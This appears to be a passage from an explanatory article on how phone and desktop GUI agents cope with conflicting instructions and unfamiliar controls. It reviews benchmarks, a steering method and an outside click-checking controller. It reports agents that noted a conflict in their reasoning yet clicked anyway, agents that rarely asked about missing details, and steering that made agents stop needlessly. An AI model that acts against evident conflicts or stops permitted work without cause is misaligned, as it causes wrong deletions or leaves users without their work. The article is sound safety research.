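Researchers have mostly tested whether agents are cautious without prompting by giving them faulty instructions. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) uses screenshots and instructions from three collections of recorded phone tasks. Two AI models rewrote the instructions so that each contained one conflict, and two people checked the results. In 1,122 cases the conflict is within the wording, such as a request to click the delete button to save a file. In another 1,174 the instruction conflicts with the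 screen, such as a request to click the red button when every button is blue. The correct response is to end the task and report the conflict.

The table shows how often four models chose the right action on the test instructions. "With a reminder" means the model was prompted to check, before acting, that the instruction made sense and fitted the screen.

| Model | Original instructions | Conflict in the wording | Conflict with the screen |
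|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 with a reminder | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a reminder | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with a reminder | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| AgentCPM-GUI with a reminder | 84.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Without a reminder, the models rarely stopped. GPT-5 performed the type of action the original instruction required in about three quarters of the conflict cases. AgentCPM-GUI, the best at ordinary tasks, almost never stopped. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may be more careful.

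Huang and colleagues describe outputs in which some models mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway. A warning that reaches only the model's reasoning may therefore have no effect on the click.

Agents are also slow to ask questions. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 240 tasks for 25 phone apps at four levels of clarity. For a McDonald's order, the clearest version lists every step, the next describes the full order without the steps, the third names only the meal, and the vaguest asks for a hamburger meal. A language model played the user and answered the agent's questions using a list of what the user wanted. The missing details deliberately differed from the app's defaults, so an agent that didn't ask would usually get them wrong.

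Sun and colleagues tested seven agents, four of which could ask questions. On average, these four obtained between 2.4% and 17.7% of the missing details by asking. Most of their questions were reasonable, which suggests that they seldom noticed that anything was missing. Sun and colleagues also reran incomplete tasks that one agent, Fairy, had solved, this time with questions switched off, and Fairy failed all of them. Failure was likely because the missing details were non-default ones, so the result is weak evidence of how often guessing would succeed in ordinary use.

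Both benchmarks test conflicting or unclear instructions more than unfamiliar controls. In the archive program, the instruction is clear and the correct icon is on the screen. Lu and colleagues' task with ten identical items is closer to this case. Most general-purpose models solved it, so they hovered over the items without a reminder. Five of the six agents built specially for operating interfaces solved only 8.0% to 14.7%, while random clicking would solve 10%. Even this task gives a stronger hint to search than the archive toolbar does, because its instruction names a message that appears nowhere on the screen, whereas an icon with an arrow suggests an answer.

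### What a warning inside the model can do

A reminder raised GPT-5's rate of correct stops to about half without hurting its ordinary work, but had almost no effect on AgentCPM-GUI. Operators can't assume that a model will act on a written warning, so they need to test each model.

Lu and colleagues tried something closer to a warning about an unfamiliar interface. They added two sentences to GPT-6 Astra's instructions for two tasks in which moving the mouse shifts the view instead of the pointer. One was an instruction to explore before attempting the task, and the other described the environment as "egocentric", their term for this kind of control. On 50 cases of each task, success rose from 56% to 82% at finding a hidden message and from 2% to 22% at dragging a shape. An unfamiliarity signal could justify only the instruction to explore, because the other sentence describes what the agent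 has to discover. The researchers did not test the sentences separately, so the effect of the instruction to explore on its own is unknown.

Another option is to change the model's internal numbers. Huang and colleagues' method, ConflictGuard, combines the reminder with such a change. They first compared the hidden state $h$ in one of the model's layers on matching pairs of sound and conflicting instructions. This gave one direction for each type of conflict, $d_1$ and $d_2$, along which the pairs differ. A further direction, $v$, separates replies that end the task from replies that click. When the agent runs, a gate $m$ opens if the hidden state points far enough along either conflict direction:

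$$m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h, d_1) > \theta_1 \ \text{ or } \ \cos(h, d_2) > \theta_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad h' = h + m\,\alpha\,v$$

The thresholds $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ control how easily the gate opens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push towards stopping. In practice, the method reads $h$ in one layer and adds $v$ in several. When the gate is closed, this part of the method has no effect.

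Across five open models, the average rate of correct stops rose from 6.9% to 58.6%, while accuracy on the original instructions fell by 2.6 points. That accuracy fell much further when the researchers removed the gate and pushed the model towards stopping on every screen, from 70.8% to 46.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 76.8% to 29.2% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

Even the gated version can do more harm than good if conflicts are rare. If 10 of 1,000 instructions contained a conflict, ConflictGuard would add about five correct stops and lose about 26 correct actions. The added stops would equal the lost actions if about 4.8% of instructions contained a conflict. An operator may accept losing more correct actions than it gains in correct stops, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a wrong deletion.

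ConflictGuard was less effective when the conflict became apparent only after several steps. On 50 longer tasks of this kind, Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 36% with ConflictGuard, 12% with the reminder alone, and 2% with neither.

An unfamiliarity signal could open the same kind of gate, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. Pushing the agent towards stopping would be a crude response to an unknown icon, because hovering over it might be enough. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so users of commercial agents have to rely on words or on a check outside the model.

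### A check between the choice and the click

An outside check works even if the model would have ignored the warning. The controller that carries out the agent's actions holds each proposed click until the check has finished. A check for unfamiliar controls could work as follows:

1. The agent proposes a click at certain coordinates.
2. The controller looks up the control at that point in the accessibility tree. If the tree has no entry there, the controller uses the boxes from a visual detector.
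3. It computes the signals, such as whether the control has a name, whether a neighbouring icon looks nearly the same, whether the program is new to the operator, and how widely repeated clicks scatter.
4. It estimates how much damage a wrong click could do and whether the agent could undo it.
5. It allows the click or chooses a response, such as hovering or asking the user.
6. Just before releasing the click, it takes a new screenshot and confirms that the target hasn't changed.

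The signals in step 3 can be quick to compute. GEM added about 0.05 seconds per sample, although sampling ten clicks requires ten answers from the model. Step 4 is harder in an unfamiliar program, because a controller can't estimate the harm from a mistake without information about what an icon does. The safe default is to treat an unknown control as irreversible, but this makes the check interrupt more often.

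Small error rates add up over a task. Suppose the check raises a false alarm on 5% of correct actions, and a task takes 30 correct steps. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{30} \approx 0.79.$$

About four in five tasks would therefore have at least one unnecessary interruption, with an average of 1.5 per task. Limiting this to one task in ten would require a false-alarm rate of $1 - 0.9^{1/30}$, or about 0.35% per step. A check for missing names would far exceed that rate, since 30% of the text-free graphics that people tapped in AndroidControl had no description.

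### One notice per app or one per control?

Alarms within one program often have the same cause, so they aren't independent. If a developer left one icon unnamed, the next is probably unnamed too. If a program's windows differ greatly from the detector's reference screens, nearly every window will set off an alarm.

Suppose nine out of ten tasks take place in familiar programs, where the false-alarm rate is 1% per step. The tenth takes place in a new program, where the rate is 41%. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-step task is much lower:

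$$0.9\,(1 - 0.99^{30}) + 0.1\,(1 - 0.59^{30}) \approx 0.33$$

The average remains 1.5 alarms per task, so the interruptions are concentrated in the new program, where a task has about 12. The controller can reduce this number by keeping a record of what it has already reported. Suppose the 30 steps use 12 different controls, and each control either always sets off the alarm or never does.

| Rule for the new program | Notices in the first task | Notices when the same task recurs |
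|---|---|---|
| One for every flagged step | About 12 | About 12 |
| One for every flagged control | About 5 | 0 |
| One for the whole app | 1 | 0 |

Showing one notice per app is the least annoying rule, but the notice can come too early to be useful. In the archive program, the user would give approval when the agent opens the program and would learn nothing about the icon the agent is going to press. With one notice per control, the warning comes when the agent reaches the icon.

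The two rules can work together. When the agent opens a new program, the controller could lower its thresholds for that program without interrupting anyone. It would then interrupt only at a control that is itself suspicious and could do serious damage. The controller can easily recognize the same control later if the tree gives it a stable identifier. Otherwise it has to compare images and positions, and would show the notice again if the control were moved or redesigned.

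### Choosing a response

An agent can respond to an alarm without stopping the task. The possible responses have different drawbacks and work under different conditions.

| Response | Cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hover over the control or read the help | One or a few extra steps | The program has tooltips or accurate help |
| Try the control and undo the result | Several steps and possible side effects | Undo restores everything that matters |
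| Pass the step to a stronger model | A slower, more expensive answer | The stronger model knows more about this control |
| Ask the user | A person's time, and a wait for the answer | The user is available and knows the answer |
| Stop | An unfinished task | Half-finished work does no harm |

Handing the task to a stronger model is the response least certain to help in an obscure program. GEM's hand-off to GPT-4o raised accuracy on public phone apps, but no model has been trained on the contractor's icons. A stronger model might still try hovering over them to see their tooltips.

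A question works best if it contains the information the user needs to answer it. Sun and colleagues counted a question as poor if it repeated an earlier one, concerned something the user had no stake in, offered no options to choose from, or asked about a trivial step such as whether to click "confirm". The user's answer helps only if the agent can carry it out. Even with step-by-step instructions, Fairy completed 66.7% of the key steps, compared with 81.3% for another agent, AutoGLM. The researchers traced this to unreliable tree data, which left some controls unmarked.

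A simple rule for asking compares the expected damage with the interruption. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is wrong, $L$ the time needed to repair the damage and $c$ the time that a question takes. If the user always knows the answer, asking saves time on average when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose asking a question takes two minutes. Based on rough estimates from AnyAppBench, the chance of a wrong step is about 9% in the original apps and 12% in the new ones. Asking then saves time on average if a mistake would take more than 22 minutes to repair in an original app, or more than 17 minutes in a new one. Knowing only that the app is new therefore changes the decision just for mistakes that take between 17 and 22 minutes to repair. In both kinds of app, the agent should go ahead if it risks only opening the wrong menu, and ask if it risks permanently deleting something.

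Signals about a single control can matter more. If two nearly identical icons raise the chance of error to 50%, asking is worthwhile if the mistake would take more than four minutes to repair.

### Some answers appear only after an action

Lu and colleagues designed their benchmark, LatentGUIWorld, around the evidence that an agent needs in order to act correctly. They distinguish three levels:

- **I0.** What the agent already knows and what the screen shows are enough. In the ordinary dragging task, the object follows the pointer exactly.
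- **I1.** The agent has to act, and the result shows the answer directly. Hovering over an item displays its message.
- **I2.** The agent has to act and then compare the result with its own action. The new screenshot is not enough.

A rotation task illustrates I2. The agent drags a slider to align part of a picture with its surroundings. Dragging the slider $\Delta x$ pixels turns the part by $\Delta\theta = k\,\Delta x$ degrees, and $k$ varies between cases, sometimes in sign. If a drag of 40 pixels turns the part by 20 degrees, then $k$ is 0.5, and a remaining gap of 60 degrees requires another 120 pixels. The new screenshot shows the gap, but the agent can work out the 120 pixels only if it also considers its first drag.

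For I1 and I2 tasks, no amount of looking at the first screen will do. Suppose several hidden settings produce the same first screen, with probabilities $q_1, \ldots, q_K$, and each requires a different action. An agent that must commit without a probe succeeds at most as often as the most likely setting occurs:

$$P(\text{success}) \le \max_i q_i$$

A detector that only observes the screen gives identical screens identical scores, which also limits its AUROC. Suppose two firms have archive programs that look the same, but the leftmost icon stores records in one and deletes them in the other. If the agent presses that icon in both, it is right once and wrong once, and the tied pair contributes one half to the AUROC. If all the test cases came in such pairs, the AUROC would be exactly 0.5, and a larger model or more training data wouldn't raise it.

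In the benchmark's task with ten items, the ordinary version and the version with a moving view can have the same first screen in all 150 pairs, so a monitor could not use that screen to distinguish them. GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of the ordinary cases and 56% of the moving-view cases.

A detector that doesn't interact with the interface can still recognise screens where a probe is worthwhile, such as those with a toolbar of similar icons without names. This is less ambitious than predicting which click is wrong.

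Ordinary desktop software also hides some operations from the first screen. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) defines "hidden operation blindness" as a failure in which the agent needs an operation that is invisible until another action reveals it, such as a command in a closed menu. When a model labelled GPT-5.4-mini's failures, it assigned this label to 67.1% of those on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and 8.0% of those on WebForge, a set of web tasks. Labels from a single model are unreliable, but the gap is large, and desktop programs keep more commands in menus than websites do.

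Supplying more pictures didn't solve the problem. When Choi and colleagues gave the agent full screenshots from similar past tasks, the share rose to 78.8%. Cropping the screenshots to the area a past action had affected worked better, which is useful to an operator who wants to give a cautious agent examples from a program's manual.

### Separating movement from clicking

An agent can hover before it clicks only if its commands let it move the pointer without pressing. Many agents use a click command that moves the pointer and presses the button in one step, so the model receives no screenshot of any tooltip until after the press. Lu and colleagues separated these steps in an interface called Move. The model moves the pointer, receives a new screenshot, and then decides whether to press, move again or release.

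They trained LatentLearner-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on 24,000 demonstrations of the benchmark's six tasks. Scripts generated the actions, including the trial movements and corrections, and another model added a short explanation to each action. The table compares this model with two simpler versions. The last row shows results after adding reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives a reward for success. These results come from separate models, one for each pair of related tasks.

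| Version | Ten items, ordinary view | Ten items, moving view | Dragging, moving view | Rotation, inner ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click and drag as single commands | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Move, with one movement per demonstrated phase | 40.7% | 3.3% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Move, with several movements (LatentLearner-9B) | 99.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% | 11.3% |
| LatentLearner-9B with reinforcement learning | 100.0% | 75.3% | 92.0% | 27.3% |

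Both changes mattered. Without a separate movement command, the model could do no better than guess among the ten items. With the command but only one movement in each example, it still missed most of them. Across all six tasks, LatentLearner-9B succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 41.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 63.3% for GPT-6 Astra, neither of which had trained on these tasks.

Reinforcement learning also made the model better at adjusting its movements to the hidden factor. When the object responded weakly, the model moved the pointer further. The correlation between its distance-corrected movements and the ideal adjustment rose from 0.610 to 0.803.

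The test cases used new messages, new pictures and some new shapes, but the tasks and the range of hidden factors were the same as in training. The results therefore show that a model can learn to probe in games of a known kind, but not that it would stop and hover over three icons in an archive program. Training on ordinary clicking tasks in the Move format did not lower average accuracy on five standard benchmarks, which was 67.4%, compared with 66.7% for conventional training.

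### Which actions are worth a trial?

An agent can also explore a copy of a program before it does any real work and record where the same action leads to different results. In *ScreenSearch*, Solodko and Wagle (2026) did this with 11 Windows applications on virtual machines, which they reset after each run. Their system merges nearly identical screens into one state and measures how consistently each action leads to the same next state.

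For a state $s$ and an action $\sigma$, let $\bar H_\sigma$ be the entropy of the next states, scaled so that 0 means "always the same" and 1 means "evenly spread". The system averages this over the actions tried, weighted by how often it tried them ($w_\sigma$). With few trials, it stays close to a neutral value of 0.5:

$$D(s) = \sum_\sigma w_\sigma \bar H_\sigma \qquad\qquad u(s) = \frac{n}{n+20}\,D(s) + \frac{20}{n+20}\cdot 0.5$$

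Here $n$ is the number of trials. Suppose the explorer presses the storage icon in a copy of the archive program ten times. The records disappear from the list five times, and a selection prompt appears the other five. Then $D$ is 1 and $u$ is about 0.67. If all ten presses had the same result, $u$ would be 0.33. After 100 presses, $u$ would be 0.92 for an even split and 0.08 for identical results. A state that nobody has explored scores 0.5, so the score gives an agent no warning on its first visit.

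A high $D$ score can come from a hidden setting or from bad timing, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Solodko and Wagle showed this with two experiments in Notepad. In the first, the clipboard held one of two words that weren't visible on the screen, so "Paste" had different results on identical screens. In the second, the clipboard updated after an unpredictable delay. $D$ was near its maximum in both (1.0 and 0.97), and only repeated trials under known conditions could separate the two causes.

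The next experiment tested whether a probe helped with a later decision. The agent had to type a word that matched the hidden clipboard. Without a probe, it was right half the time. When it first pasted the text, read it and pressed "Undo", it was right in all 20 runs. Opening and closing the File menu was just as predictable and harmless, but accuracy stayed at 50% because the menu didn't show what was on the clipboard. A good probe therefore has to distinguish between the possibilities that affect the next action.

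The score had mixed results as a guide for exploration. Rewarding the explorer for reaching less ambiguous states as well as new ones raised a measure of new-state discovery by 8.9%, but the corresponding measure for new connections between states fell by about a fifth.

The method can also fail to distinguish storing from deleting in the archive program. Both actions clear the records from the list, so each icon would consistently lead to the same screen, and the score would fall towards zero. To tell the icons apart, the explorer would have to open the storage area afterwards and look for the records.

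### Practising in the new app

If an operator expects to use a new app often, they can let the agent practise in it first. *CoAdapt-GUI* describes a method for learning from the agent's own attempts, without human demonstrations. After each batch of attempts, another model compares successes with failures and revises written notes about procedures, common mistakes and ways to confirm a task is finished. The method also trains a small add-on to the agent's model. The notes and add-on then stay fixed while the agent attempts new tasks.

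| Success on held-out tasks | No practice | Model training only | Notes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 unseen apps, new versions of practised tasks | 27.1% | 37.5% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| 13 unseen apps, new kinds of task | 38.6% | 40.0% | 48.1% | 52.9% |

The notes mattered more when the test contained new kinds of task. They may carry over better than the training because they describe how the app works, while the training may adapt the model to particular tasks. The notes also included procedures from other apps in the same category, if there were any. Practice helped less with apps from unfamiliar categories. Success rose from 47.2% to 70.4% in categories that the earlier training had covered, but only from 29.4% to 34.3% in new categories, a gain of two or three out of roughly 51 test episodes.

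It also required a lot of computing time. Twenty rounds in one app took 9 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor, with up to 160 attempts. The method needs a program that checks whether each attempt succeeded, and an archive program built for one firm has no such check. An unfamiliarity alarm could help an operator decide which apps justify this effort, but practice comes too late for an agent that has already opened the program and is about to click.

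### Probes have effects of their own

Even cautious actions can have side effects. Opening a message may mark it as read and notify the sender. Typing in a search box may send the words to a server. Undo may restore a document, but an automatic backup may still contain the change. Hovering is usually safe, but it can open a menu that covers the next target.

Restricting the agent to one program doesn't contain these effects completely. Solodko and Wagle allowed their explorer to use only the target application's controls, but it still triggered 43 transitions into other software, such as system dialogs. That is very few compared with the million screenshots they recorded, but a single file dialog is enough to overwrite a document. For any use outside a sandbox, they recommend authorisation and a barrier before irreversible actions. *CoAdapt-GUI* confines practice to resettable emulators because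 exploration can trigger irreversible actions or expose private data.

The controller should treat a probe like any other action. It can always allow hovering, allow a reversible trial only where undo has worked before, and require all other probes to run in a copy of the program.

### The archive program, from cue to decision

The user asks the agent to put last year's invoices into storage. When the agent opens the archive program, the controller finds that the program isn't on the firm's list of known software and lowers its thresholds without interrupting anyone. The agent opens the right folder and selects the invoices. The folder and the invoices have names, so the controller doesn't raise an alarm.

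The agent then takes the box with the diagonal stroke for a sealed box and proposes a click at (96, 58). The controller finds button 15 there. The button has no accessible name or text, and its drawing matches the storage icon on 94% of its pixels. Ten repeated clicks all land on the same button, so the scatter score stays low. The controller can't tell what the button does, so it treats it as irreversible and holds the click.

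The controller first has the agent rest the pointer on each icon and take a screenshot, because this takes little effort, but no tooltips appear. The program has no help page, and a stronger model would also have to guess what the button does. Pressing the button and looking for an undo command would risk the invoices. The firm has no second copy of the program where the agent could store a test record and then look for it in the storage area.

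The agent therefore asks the user, "Which button moves records to storage: the box with an arrow pointing in, the box with an arrow pointing out, or the crossed-out box?" The user chooses the first. The interruption takes two minutes, and the controller saves the answer with a picture of the button and the program's version number.

Before moving everything, the agent stores one invoice and opens the storage area to confirm that it arrived. This check guards against mistakes that none of the signals could reveal, such as a wrong answer from the user. If the invoice is missing, the firm has lost one record instead of a year's worth.

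The next month, the agent presses the same button without an alarm. If the contractor's next update makes the storage icon also delete the local copies, the toolbar will still match the saved picture. A new version number can make the controller discard the old answer and repeat the test with one invoice, but only if the contractor remembered to change the number. The test will reveal the deletion only if the agent also checks for the local copy.
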